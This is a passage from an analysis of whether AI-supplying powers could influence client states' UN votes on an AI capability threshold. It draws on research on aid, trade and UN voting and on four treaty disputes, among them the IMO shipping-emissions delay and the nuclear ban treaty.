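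Rewards are less likely than threats to drive clients away. Clayton and colleagues find that a promise of aid gives a country less reason to rearrange its economy than a threat to stop trade does, because refusing the aid leaves it no worse off than before. A supplier that wants a client's votes for many years might therefore do better to offer cheap loans than to make threats.

### Whether firms and governments want the same thing

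A supplier's companies do not always want what its government wants. Chipmakers and cloud providers would rather keep a customer than punish it for a vote, and may lobby their government against a cut-off. This makes the government's threats less believable, though Anthropic's objections did not stop the June order.

Companies can also give clients a different view of AI's dangers from that of the companies' home government. During the dispute, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, ABC News reported. Washington's scheme for reviewing models is voluntary. A ministry that adopted Anthropic's view of AI safety might therefore favour a stricter rule than Washington does.

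The client's companies may also disagree. A hospital chain that rents an American model has reason to oppose a strict threshold, while a local developer of smaller models might welcome one that held back its largest foreign rivals. Domestic pressure could therefore push a client towards its supplier's position or away from it.

This objection is strongest against reliance on the supplier's evidence and pressure from inside the client state, because both routes depend on companies. It matters less for a bargain or threat between governments. A government can order its companies to stop supplying a client, and only the client's government can cast its vote.

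### Bargaining between two suppliers

A rival supplier reduces the harm from a cut-off. Suppose the client in the earlier example could move to a Chinese cloud for $15 million instead of losing $50 million. Moving would cost less than the $20 million it would give up to vote freely, so a threat from Washington would fail even if it were certain to be carried out. The client might not have to move, since its American supplier would know that it could.

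Switching to the rival protects a client only if the rival can replace what the client would lose, which is easier for cloud services than for chips, and does not object to the same vote. If both powers opposed a strict limit, a client that voted for it could annoy both, and switching would not protect it.

A client can also get a better deal without voting freely. If Washington wants a vote against a UN text and Beijing wants one in favour, the client can ask both for offers and take the better one. It gets cheaper computing, but it votes for a supplier's position rather than its own.

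Tran's study of South Korea, Singapore and India is the most detailed account of such bargaining in AI. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix, two Korean companies with factories in China, keep sending American equipment to those factories without a separate licence for each shipment. Korea had leverage because it makes more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips, so overly strict controls could have pushed an important American ally towards Beijing.

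Singapore works with both powers on particular projects without joining either side overall. It can do this partly because its strengths are in data services and rules, which are easier to connect to different partners than a chip factory is. India tries to change what the powers are arguing about. As G20 chair in 2023, it steered discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

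India's approach is the most relevant to poorer clients because it relies more on persuasion and diplomatic networks than on factories. A group of small states could also try to link a limit on dangerous models to guaranteed access to safe ones. But India had a large market and many engineers, and it could set the G20's agenda as chair.

All three countries are far more capable than most clients. Tran does not examine their votes on AI or claim a full causal theory of their behaviour. Even Korea's success was fragile, because by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. Korea responded by investing in its own AI models. A country that makes no chips would have less to offer Washington for a waiver and less money to prepare for losing it.

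## Do aid and trade change how states vote at the UN?

The General Assembly has held too few recorded votes on AI to show whether AI suppliers influence their clients' votes. The closest evidence comes from foreign aid and trade, which political scientists have compared with UN votes since the 1960s. American aid seems to bring the United States some extra votes, though usually not many, and mainly on questions it considers important. The results for Chinese trade and aid are mixed. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether aid and trade lead countries to agree with a power or whether countries that already agree with it receive more of them.

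### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of a year's votes on which a country votes the same way as the United States. Researchers count abstentions differently. Suppose the United States votes no on ten resolutions, and a client votes no on two of them, abstains on four and votes yes on four. If only identical votes count as agreement, the client's score is 20 per cent. If an abstention counts as half an agreement, the score is 40 per cent, and if abstentions are left out of the total, it is 33 per cent.

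The choice of measure matters if a client state under pressure switches from voting yes to abstaining on a resolution the United States opposes. The first measure does not change, so a study using it will miss the effect.

Scores also change with the agenda. The table shows an invented country that always opposes the United States on one war and always agrees with it on trade.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
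|---|---|---|
| Votes on the war | 8, all against the US | 2, all against the US |
| Votes on trade | 2, all with the US | 8, all with the US |
| Agreement with the US | 20% | 80% |

The country's score quadruples because the war has died down and the Assembly has moved on to trade. If its American aid happened to rise in the second year, a researcher could easily conclude that the aid had bought its votes.

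Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, address this problem by estimating each state's *ideal point*, its position on a line that represents attitudes to the American-led international order. Each resolution divides the line. States on one side tend to vote yes, those on the other tend to vote no, and those near the division tend to abstain. Some resolutions return year after year in almost the same words, so different years can be put on one scale. The country in the table opposes the same war resolution both times, so its ideal point stays the same, but it would move if the country started to abstain on that resolution.

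The distance between two countries' ideal points measures how much they disagree. It ranges from 0 for identical positions to about 5.4, according to *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025).

A single scale cannot capture every disagreement between states. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, found that conflict between rich and poor countries formed a second dimension of voting from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. AI limits could also divide states in an unfamiliar way, since Finland and the United States are usually close but disagree about testing models before release.

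### Which came first

China gave Costa Rica a $100 million football stadium after the country chose to become its trading partner, according to The Journalist's Resource. A study comparing Chinese gifts with friendliness towards China would find both in Costa Rica, even though the friendly decision came before the stadium.

Cause and effect can also be hard to separate when the money comes first. If a party that admires China wins an election, it might sign a contract with Huawei and then start voting with China at the UN. The contract would come before the votes, but the election would have caused both.

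Most studies compare each country with itself over time. This removes the influence of things that stay the same, such as location or colonial history, but not the influence of a change of government. Researchers therefore look for changes in aid or trade that are unrelated to the country's own politics.

### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten temporary members, which serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row. A temporary member's vote therefore becomes much more valuable for two years and then loses that value on a fixed date, whatever its government thinks of the United States.

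Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared American aid to developing countries during and outside their terms on the Council between 1946 and 2001. A country's aid was on average 59 per cent higher while it served, an increase of about $16 million a year in 1996 prices.

Kuziemko and Werker judged how busy the Security Council was each year by counting the *New York Times* articles that mentioned it. In the busiest third of years, members received nearly 170 per cent more aid than usual, an increase of about $45 million, while in the quietest third they received essentially no extra aid. Countries start campaigning for seats years in advance, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

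The timing of the aid also suggests that Washington was paying for votes. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council, with no increase the year before. It stayed high during the term, then returned almost immediately to its earlier level. If the country had simply become friendlier to the United States, or had used its seat to draw attention to its poverty, the extra aid would probably have lasted longer.

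The size of the increase is much less certain than its existence. The margin of error for busy years runs from about 14 per cent to more than 500 per cent. The estimate also depends heavily on years in which countries received no aid. When Kuziemko and Werker left those years out, the increase in busy years was only about 40 per cent.

A power can also reward votes through organisations it influences. Every director of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had been American, and its aid to Council members rose by 63 per cent in years when the Council was busy. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which covers Council votes from 1960 to 2015, argues that Washington gives aid directly to governments Americans like and uses International Monetary Fund loans to reward those they distrust.

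Governments can also use trade to influence votes. *The Geoeconomics of Imports* finds that after a country wins a Council seat, the United States charges lower duties on its goods and federal agencies buy more from its companies. The growth in American imports comes mainly from "swing" countries, whose support is uncertain. The countries whose sales to the United States grow most also vote more closely with it, though the United States may have bought more from countries that would have agreed anyway.

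Kuziemko and Werker did not measure whether the extra aid changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. Sponsors also tend to hold back resolutions they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote, so the voting record does not show which Council members resisted American offers. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq, and the United States cut its aid.

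### Aid and votes in the General Assembly

Every client state has a vote in the General Assembly, and researchers who have tried to measure aid's effect on those votes directly have reached conflicting results. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2020) traces the research back to a 1964 study, which found that American aid affected votes on some issues, including whether to admit Communist China to the UN. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2006) lists six earlier studies that linked aid to votes and four that found it ineffective. One of those four examined the Reagan administration's attempt in the 1980s to tie aid to UN votes, which is perhaps the closest precedent for an AI supplier that openly demanded votes.

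Dreher and colleagues suspected that earlier results conflicted because most researchers had not separated types of aid. They expected governments to vote with a donor most readily in return for aid they could spend as they liked, because governments value that aid most. They tested this on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002.

To separate cause from effect, Dreher and colleagues used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Donors tend to favour the same countries, so aid from these four should help predict American aid. But earlier research suggested that the four ignored how recipients voted at the UN. Dreher and colleagues therefore looked only at the part of American aid that the four donors' aid could predict, which should not include rewards for voting with the United States.

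By this method, a country that received American programme aid (aid not tied to a particular project) worth 1 per cent of its GDP agreed with the United States on about two more votes per hundred. But such aid averaged only about 0.2 per cent of GDP, so the average effect was less than half a vote per hundred.

Most of the effect of American aid on votes came from money paid straight into the recipient government's budget and from grants that did not have to be spent on American goods. Loans had no clear effect. Neither did aid for particular projects, once Dreher and colleagues had allowed for reverse causation. They found no comparable pattern for other large Western donors or Japan.

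The effects of budget support and untied grants were more than twice as large on votes that the US State Department considered important. In 2000, these included votes on the American embargo of Cuba and on a treaty limiting missile defences. Budget support worth 1 per cent of GDP would still change only about half a vote out of ten important votes. This average could mean that every government becomes slightly more likely to vote with the US, or that most ignore the money while a few vote as Washington asks.

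The method has two weaknesses. Aid from the four donors predicts American aid only weakly, which makes the estimates unreliable. The donors' aid may also reflect political changes that affect votes. If an elected government replaces a dictatorship, for example, Denmark may send more aid while the new government moves closer to Washington for its own reasons. Dreher and colleagues adjust for how democratic each country is, but their seven-point scale cannot capture everything that changes when a new government takes over.

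Aid might have the greatest effect on close votes, since a power has little reason to pay for votes on a resolution that will pass almost unanimously, but the evidence for this is weak. Dreher and colleagues cite a related study in which leaving out nearly unanimous votes did not change the results.

### Trade with China

Private companies carry out much of the world's trade, so a government cannot easily increase it just before a vote. But if trade makes a country dependent, it might influence votes for years. Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2021) tested this using China's rapid economic growth and the falling cost of air travel, two changes that most countries did not choose. Both made some countries more dependent on particular partners than others, for reasons such as what they produced or where they were. Countries moved politically towards the partners they came to depend on, as measured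 by UN votes, formal alliances and other measures.

This is the strongest evidence that economic dependence can come before political agreement. But a country can change its position without any pressure. A government that sells much of its copper to China has good reason to want China to prosper, and might vote with China even if Beijing never mentioned the UN.

Studies of China's trade alone give less consistent results. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) found that African and Latin American countries that traded more with China between 1992 and 2006 moved closer to it in foreign policy. Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) concluded that the United States should expand its own trade with both regions if it wanted influence there.

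Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019), in *Power Plays and Balancing Acts*, however, found that African countries that traded more with China moved closer to the United States in their UN votes overall, and towards China only on human rights. Governments with strong Chinese ties may be using their votes to stay on good terms with Washington too. A client state that buys its AI from China might do the same.

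The link between trade and a country's position also depends on what China wants from it. Kastner's *Buying Influence?* (2016) compared countries' trade with China to their positions on Taiwan, on Tibet and on whether to treat China as a market economy, a status that makes it harder to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. Countries that depended more on Chinese trade were more likely to grant the status, but the evidence on Taiwan and Tibet was ambiguous. These findings are correlations, and countries friendly to China may have been more likely both to trade with it and to grant the status.

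Wang, Pearson and Kastner (2023), in *Do China's Foreign Economic Ties Lead to Influence Abroad?*, examined how countries reacted to China's actions in Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Countries with closer economic ties to China criticised it less, and some supported it. But the effect varied with the kind of tie, and a country's level of democracy and development mattered more. Research on AI should account for this too, since poor and authoritarian states may be more likely both to buy Chinese technology and to agree with China, without either causing the other.

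Few of these studies examine cases in which a country must choose between the United States and China. Wu, Pan and Fu (2015) point out that research usually covers American and Chinese influence separately and neglects votes on which the two powers oppose each other. A country that buys American chips and Chinese network equipment would face that choice if the two powers disagreed about an AI limit.

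### Chinese aid and loans

Much of what people call Chinese aid is closer to business. Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, studied this commercial aid because earlier research had found that China gives it mainly for economic reasons, which would make it less likely to be a reward for past votes. They found that recipients' votes in the General Assembly moved closer to China's, though not under all conditions.

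Chinese lending may reduce support for China at the UN. *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* finds that African countries that borrowed more from China supported it less at the UN, while those with more Chinese trade and investment supported it more. In countries at high risk of a debt crisis, higher interest rates were associated with less support, and longer repayment periods with more. The loans may have caused resentment as repayments fell due. However, the study's attempt to rule out reverse causation relies on each country's debt to China as a share of GDP. That debt comes from earlier loans, which China may have made for political reasons, so it is weak evidence that lending changed support rather than the reverse.

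Infrastructure projects seem to have had little lasting effect. China launched the Belt and Road Initiative, its global infrastructure programme, in 2013. *Blame It on China?* (2025) uses votes from 1980 to 2024 to look for a break in the trend that year. It finds that countries' votes moved towards China's, but the shift soon faded. Participants stayed closer to China than other countries did, but they moved no closer. The shift also seems too early to be an effect of infrastructure, because China could have built very little in the programme's first year.

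### Networks and other digital technology

Digital infrastructure is more like AI than roads or football stadiums are, but research has not yet isolated its effect on UN votes, including the effect of the Digital Silk Road. That initiative increasingly covers AI, according to DFRLab (2026), a research group that studies digital influence.

Africa would be the obvious place for such a study, because Huawei built an estimated 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). But African governments chose Chinese suppliers deliberately, in several cases for openly political reasons. Simply comparing countries' Huawei networks with their votes would therefore not separate the influence of the equipment from the views that led governments to buy it.

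A better study would compare countries that wanted the same equipment but received it at different times, for example because a company in Shenzhen had production delays. If each country's votes changed when its equipment arrived, its government's earlier views probably would not explain the change. Chip licences could allow a similar test if Washington did not delay them for political reasons.

In November 2018, a UN General Assembly committee passed a Russian resolution on cybercrime by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) compared the result with the organisation's earlier research on what states wanted for the internet. Every country it had identified as favouring a global, open internet voted no, while nearly all those that favoured strong state control voted yes. Governments' existing views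 thus predicted their votes well. Their suppliers may have helped to form those views, but there is little sign that many governments voted against their own views under pressure.

### From aid and trade to AI supply

The research on aid suggests that AI packages would be an inefficient way to buy votes. Governments seem to give votes in return for money they can spend freely, whereas a full-stack export package gives them particular products from particular companies. Chinese AI projects often come with loans, and American loans had no clear effect on votes. The sums are also small so far. Washington's $50 million for Pax Silica is only slightly more than the extra aid one developing country could expect for a busy year on the Security Council, even before adjusting for inflation.

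Buying enough votes in the General Assembly could be expensive. In the earlier example, a limit failed because 25 of its supporters abstained. At the Security Council's busy-year rate of $45 million each, those abstentions would cost more than $1.1 billion in 1996 prices. The real cost would probably be lower, because one vote among 193 is worth less than one among 15, and Washington might need to pay only the governments with no strong view.

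But evidence from aid is a poor guide to how states respond to threats to cut off AI services. A government that loses a grant can cut spending or borrow, while a tax office that loses its cloud service may have to stop work the same day. Most of these studies also measure the effects of increases in aid, so they would miss a client that votes with its supplier to avoid a cut-off, because its aid would not change. AI suppliers could therefore have more influence than the aid estimates suggest, especially over clients without a second supplier.

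The larger effects on important votes are probably more relevant to AI limits, because Washington, which opposes global control of AI, would be likely to treat a vote on a strict threshold as important. A supplier might also change developing states' votes on a threshold more easily than their votes on resolutions that return every year, such as those on Cuba or Palestine. Most governments decided long ago how to vote on those resolutions, but few developing states have a settled view on where an AI threshold should lie.

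The United States does not seem to demand general political agreement from its AI customers. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026) finds that the Gulf states vote much as China does at the UN, despite their security ties to the United States. The United Arab Emirates, one of these states, still got some of the easiest terms for American chips, so its ordinary UN votes evidently did not matter much to the United States.

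Research on trade points to a slower kind of influence. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) finds that countries' UN votes kept becoming more alike until 2022, although trade had stopped growing as a share of the world economy after 2007. It suggests that coalitions of developing countries may explain this. A state that depends on American or Chinese AI may therefore give the G77 coalition's view as much weight as its supplier country's, at least until AI matters as much to its economy as its main exports do.

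## What happened when a great power opposed a global limit?

The research on aid and trade averages over thousands of UN votes, most of which mattered little to either power. Disputes over global limits are rarer but more like a vote on an AI threshold. In the four cases below, many states wanted a limit that at least one great power opposed. Six months after most governments had backed a charge on shipping emissions, opponents succeeded in delaying it, but opponents of a ban on nuclear weapons persuaded few developing states to reject it.

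### Genetically modified crops

The Cartagena Protocol is a treaty on trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. A company must get a country's consent before sending it a modified seed for planting, and the country can refuse even if scientists are unsure whether the crop would do harm. The European Union promoted this "precautionary principle". The United States, the largest exporter of such products, argued for "sound science", meaning a government should have evidence of harm before it blocks a product.

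This is the closest of the four cases to AI, because two large economies wanted opposite things from the same smaller states. The United States had no vote because it had never joined the protocol's parent treaty, but it negotiated alongside Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which also exported crops. In February 1999 this group blocked a draft that most other governments supported. The text negotiators adopted in January 2000 has lighter rules for grain sold as food or animal feed, which makes up most of the trade.

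The protocol had 103 signatures by June 2001, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. A signature shows only that a government intends to join, so the United States and the European Union could still compete over ratification.

Schneider and Urpelainen argue in *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* (2013) that when two powers disagree over a treaty, the one that prefers existing rules will discourage other states from ratifying, while the one that wants new rules will entice them to ratify. A state's decision should depend on its ties to each power. For example, a Balkan government hoping to join the EU would gain by ratifying, while a Central American one that sells its fruit to the United States might prefer to wait. In their statistical analysis of ratifications, states'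 relations with the two powers and dependence on them influenced whether they ratified, which supports the theory.

In *Rival Regulatory Regimes in International Environmental Politics*, Schulze and Tosun (2016) found that countries that relied more on the United States as a market for their food exports tended to be less likely to ratify, while countries that had applied for EU membership were more likely to. They suggest that the two effects may have different causes. An applicant has to adopt EU law anyway, so ratifying requires little more of it, while a food exporter may worry about its sales.

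But a food exporter may also dislike the protocol for its own reasons. Argentina signed it but had not ratified it twenty years later. The country grows a lot of genetically modified soya, so it would probably have stayed out even if it had sold nothing to the United States.

Egypt's experience is more direct evidence of pressure. In 2003 Egypt withdrew its support for an American complaint at the World Trade Organization against the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops. The United States then shelved plans for a free-trade agreement with Egypt. Egypt ratified the protocol anyway, perhaps because Europe was a larger market for its goods.

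Mexico, which sent most of its exports to the United States, ratified the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety early, in 2002. A year later it agreed with the United States and Canada on lenient documentation rules for shipments of genetically modified grain. A state that depends on American or Chinese AI could similarly vote for an AI limit and then enforce it leniently.

American opposition did not stop the Cartagena Protocol from spreading. It took effect in September 2003 and now has more than 170 members, though many were slow to join. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) dates Algeria's membership to 2004, Angola's to 2009 and Afghanistan's to 2013. War and weak ministries could explain some of these delays just as well as American influence. Similar delays would do more damage to an AI treaty, because a threshold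 set in 2027 might mean little by 2036.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when national courts fail to. It can try citizens of a state that has not joined if they commit the crime in a member state's territory. The US government worried that the court could try American soldiers abroad, even though the United States had never accepted its authority.

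Senegal was the first country to ratify the International Criminal Court's treaty, in February 1999. Within eight years, more than half of the world's states had joined, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China and India (Simmons 2009, *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*).

The United States could not prevent the court from opening, so it sought exceptions. From 2002 it asked governments one by one, members and non-members alike, to promise never to surrender Americans to the court. Congress passed a law that cut military aid to members that refused. The law exempted NATO countries and several other allies, including Japan, so it mainly threatened poorer states. In July 2003 the US government suspended military aid to 35 countries, and Congress later threatened to cut some economic aid as well.

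About a hundred governments signed. Colombia, which relied on American help against its guerrillas, signed within three months of the suspension. But the total overstates the effect of the threat, because many of the signatories had not joined the court and gave up little by signing.

More than fifty governments publicly refused to sign, including Kenya, Mali, South Africa, Brazil and Ecuador. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, Kelley (2007) studied why some states signed and others did not, and found that American power and the threat to military aid explained only part of the pattern. Many governments that refused cited the court's moral value and the importance of keeping their commitments. These reasons could have been a cover for other motives, but they fit Kelley's finding that states that had strongly supported the court, and members with a strong rule of law at home,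 were more likely to refuse.

Kelley's findings suggest that pressure works better before a state has committed itself. Kenya could cite its treaty commitment when American diplomats pressed it, and breaking that commitment would have damaged its reputation. A government that has never taken a position on an AI threshold has no such commitment to defend.

The EU asked its members and candidate countries not to accept the American version of the agreement. Romania, then a candidate, had signed one soon after the United States asked, but never ratified it.

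The aid cuts also hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American armies while China offered those armies training, and in 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to shooting oneself in the foot. Congress removed the limits on training that year and the remaining limits on military aid in early 2008. The states that refused therefore lost some of their aid for about five years at most, and the court kept its members.

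### Shipping emissions

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan called the Net-Zero Framework. The framework would limit the emissions from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel and tighten the limit over time. A ship over the limit would have to buy "remedial units" at a price that depended on how far over it was, and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries cut emissions from their shipping.

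Governments still had to adopt the framework that October. The United States could not avoid the framework's effects by staying out, because other countries would apply the rules to American ships in their ports and to the foreign ships that carry most American trade.

In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), four members of the US cabinet, said in a joint statement that the United States would not accept an environmental agreement that burdened it unfairly. By October, the United States was making specific threats. SpaceDaily, in an AFP interview with IMO secretary-general Arsenio Dominguez, lists sanctions, visa freezes and port levies against countries that did not vote as Washington wanted. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* also lists tariffs.

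Some of the pressure targeted delegates personally. Eight European envoys, officials and observers confirmed that delegates had reported threats against them, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*. One European official described summonses to the US embassy in London and "threats of family members losing visas". Dominguez told AFP that he had not experienced a meeting like this one in 28 years.

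Blocking adoption directly would have been difficult. Adoption needed two thirds of the votes cast, and only states that had joined the relevant part of an IMO pollution treaty could vote. ENGINE's *Support builds for IMO framework amid US pressure* (2025) calculated that, if 64 of those states voted, Washington would have to turn 15 yes votes into no votes. It also reported that a few governments that had abstained or voted no in April now supported the framework.

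On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. This vote was easier for the opponents to win because it needed only a simple majority. Lloyd's List reported that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight states absent. It would have failed if four of the 57 had voted no, or if eight had abstained.

Several governments that had backed the framework in April voted in October to postpone it, including China, India, Colombia, Kenya, Liberia, the Bahamas, Panama and Saint Kitts and Nevis (Little Bunker 2025). Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea moved from support to abstention, according to Marine Link. Some Pacific states moved the other way. They had abstained in April because they found the framework too weak, but in October Pacific countries were among the main opponents of the delay.

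Liberia, Panama, the Bahamas and Saint Kitts and Nevis earn money by registering foreign-owned ships. An American fee on ships flying their flags would have given owners a reason to register elsewhere, and switching takes little time. These countries stood to lose an important business, and the United States was asking them only to wait a year.

Trade with the United States explains the other votes less well. Mexico depends on the American market more than almost any other country, but it opposed the delay, as did Brazil and Chile. A port fee was little threat to countries as large as India and China, which may have had their own objections to the framework. A team at University College London concluded that American and Saudi pressure was central but that the reasons for the shift were hard to separate, according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*.

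The following week, many of the delegations that had been against adopting the framework were negotiating how it would work in detail. They may have changed their votes while still holding the same view of the policy.

The delay left the framework open to further challenge. By April 2026 Panama had joined Argentina and Liberia in proposing a version without the fund, while the United States wanted to scrap the framework, Lin (2026) reported. At that month's talks 51 countries favoured reopening the framework, according to Sea and Job, though more countries than before defended it. In September, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that it had survived another round of talks largely intact.

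The IMO had set aside 4 December 2026 for the postponed vote but then gave the day to its regular committee, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). That committee instead approved the outline of a weaker package. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the package reopens the emissions targets and may let companies that miss them invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, rather than pay into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

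Most governments, including China and Brazil, still backed the original framework. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the failure to adopt it. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that Dominguez defended the decision not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing one at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice. The opponents needed a simple majority to get their way in October 2025, but a year later they could get much of what they wanted by continuing to object.

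### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from helping or encouraging anyone else to do so. A UN conference adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and all nine nuclear-armed states did not attend.

The United States had begun its campaign against the treaty a year earlier, when it urged its NATO allies to vote against starting negotiations rather than abstain. Most did, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that attended the 2017 conference. The United States did not need to threaten these allies, because joining the treaty would have meant giving up the protection of the American nuclear weapons they rely on for their defence. The treaty bars its members from asking another state to use nuclear weapons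 on their behalf.

Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, voted for the treaty. Swedish newspapers then reported that US defence secretary James Mattis had warned that signing it could harm military cooperation between the two countries. Sweden decided not to sign.

Most developing states had no promise of nuclear protection to lose. In October 2020, when the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was close to the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect, the United States wrote to governments that had joined and asked them to withdraw. None did, and Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification within days. Honduras sold much of its exports to the United States and received American aid, but the letter apparently contained no penalty for staying in the treaty.

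States that depend heavily on the United States still took different positions on the treaty. Palau, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia have similar agreements with the United States, which defends them and supplies much of their public money. Palau ratified the treaty, the Marshall Islands voted for it but did not sign, and Micronesia took no part in the negotiations.

Milewicz and Snidal (2016) find in *Cooperation by Treaty* that weak or dependent states generally support multilateral treaties less, partly because they have little influence over the terms, and that such states also face American pressure. This may explain why so many weak states supported the nuclear ban treaty. Its negotiations were unusual because the great powers stayed away and Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa helped to lead them, so the treaty's supporters had helped to write it.

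The treaty now has more than 70 members, but none of them has nuclear weapons, and it has not eliminated any warheads. The great powers could tolerate a vote of 122 to one because they could ignore the result.

### When pressure works

| | Modified crops | Criminal court | Shipping | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a close vote? | No; states joined one by one | No; states signed one by one | Yes, 57 to 49 | No, 122 to 1 |
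| Who were the main targets? | Countries with trade at stake | Court members without an exemption | States with shipping interests and individual delegates | American allies |
| What could a state lose? | Food exports or a trade deal | Military and some economic aid | Ship registrations, visas, exports | Nuclear protection, for allies; little for most others |
| Did another power support the limit? | Yes, the EU | Yes, the EU | Yes, the EU; China voted for delay | No nuclear power did |
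| Result | The treaty spread unevenly | Many exceptions, but the court kept its members | A delay, then a weaker text | Adopted, but without nuclear powers or their close allies |

Pressure is more likely to change the result when a vote is close. In the shipping case, the United States and Saudi Arabia needed only a few governments to change sides. The same success rate would not have stopped the nuclear ban, which would still have passed by 92 votes to 31 if 30 of its 122 supporters had voted no.

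A close vote also makes it easier to concentrate on a few targets. In October 2025 the United States could direct its threats at states with large ship registries and at the delegates in the room. In the court dispute it had to negotiate with nearly every government and keep up the pressure for years.

Threats worked better when they specified a loss that the state would notice. In April 2025 the United States warned of unspecified "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the shipping charge, and lost heavily. In October it threatened penalties including port fees and visa restrictions, and won. But in October it also asked only for a delay, and voting for a delay is easier for a government to explain at home than voting against a climate rule it has just supported. The specific penalties may therefore explain only part of the result.

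How much a penalty hurts the great power imposing it also matters. A port fee brings in money, whereas the United States lost friends in foreign armies when it cut military aid, and it eventually stopped the cuts. A target that can expect the penalty to end soon has more reason to hold out.

A second power's support helps only if it gives states something that offsets the first power's threats. EU candidates had good reason to ratify the Cartagena Protocol because they wanted to join the EU. In the shipping dispute, the EU also opposed the delay, but it could not easily protect Liberia's registry from an American port fee. A second power's support is not always necessary, since the nuclear ban passed without the support of any nuclear power.

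Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since the shipping case had several of them at once.

### How an AI threshold would compare

A General Assembly vote on an AI threshold could well be close. In November 2026, a committee approved an AI governance draft by a margin of 22 votes. If 11 governments had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the draft would have failed. If the Assembly treated a threshold as a matter of peace and security, opponents would need only a little more than a third of the votes to block it.

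The shipping case suggests that a supplier would do best to propose a delay rather than reject the threshold outright. It could move to send the threshold to an expert panel for a year, and ministries without specialists would have a genuine reason to agree. AI changes a lot in a year, and the threshold might never regain its majority. Researchers looking for a supplier's influence should watch votes on procedure as closely as votes on the limit.

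An AI supplier can easily single out countries to pressure. The American chip rule of November 2026 already names five, including Brazil, and Washington can apply pressure through each company there that needs a licence. Five votes would have been enough to reverse the shipping adjournment. But these countries are among those better able to resist, and Brazil voted against the United States on shipping. The poorest client states buy few advanced chips, so a supplier would have to threaten their access to cloud services or models, or to something other than AI.

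The penalties are fairly credible. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreign users within hours. American companies lose sales when chips are withheld from a large buyer, much as the American army lost contacts when aid was cut, but they would lose little from one small country. A delayed chip licence is also harder to expose as a penalty than a port fee, because officials can blame a security review and the client state cannot prove that the delay was connected to its vote.

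Support from a second power is the most uncertain condition. China wants the UN to make AI rules but has not endorsed a limit on AI capability. It supported the shipping framework in principle and then voted to postpone it, so client states would be unwise to count on its support when a decision is made.

The EU is a more likely counterweight. Its AI Act of 2024 set extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a lower threshold than the one in the rescinded American export rule. The EU is the largest customer for exports from several developing regions, so it could reward states that adopt a similar limit, as it did with genetically modified crops. But it could not replace their American chips or models, and few developing states outside the Balkans and eastern Europe can hope to join it.

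If the United States or China accepted a limit on AI, its influence could help the limit spread. The Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019) examined 198 environmental agreements and found that one country's ratification made others more likely to ratify far more often than it made them less likely. The United States' ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 seems to have influenced even Russia. The study relies on a statistical model of which countries followed which, so it cannot rule out that countries ratified around the same time for shared reasons.

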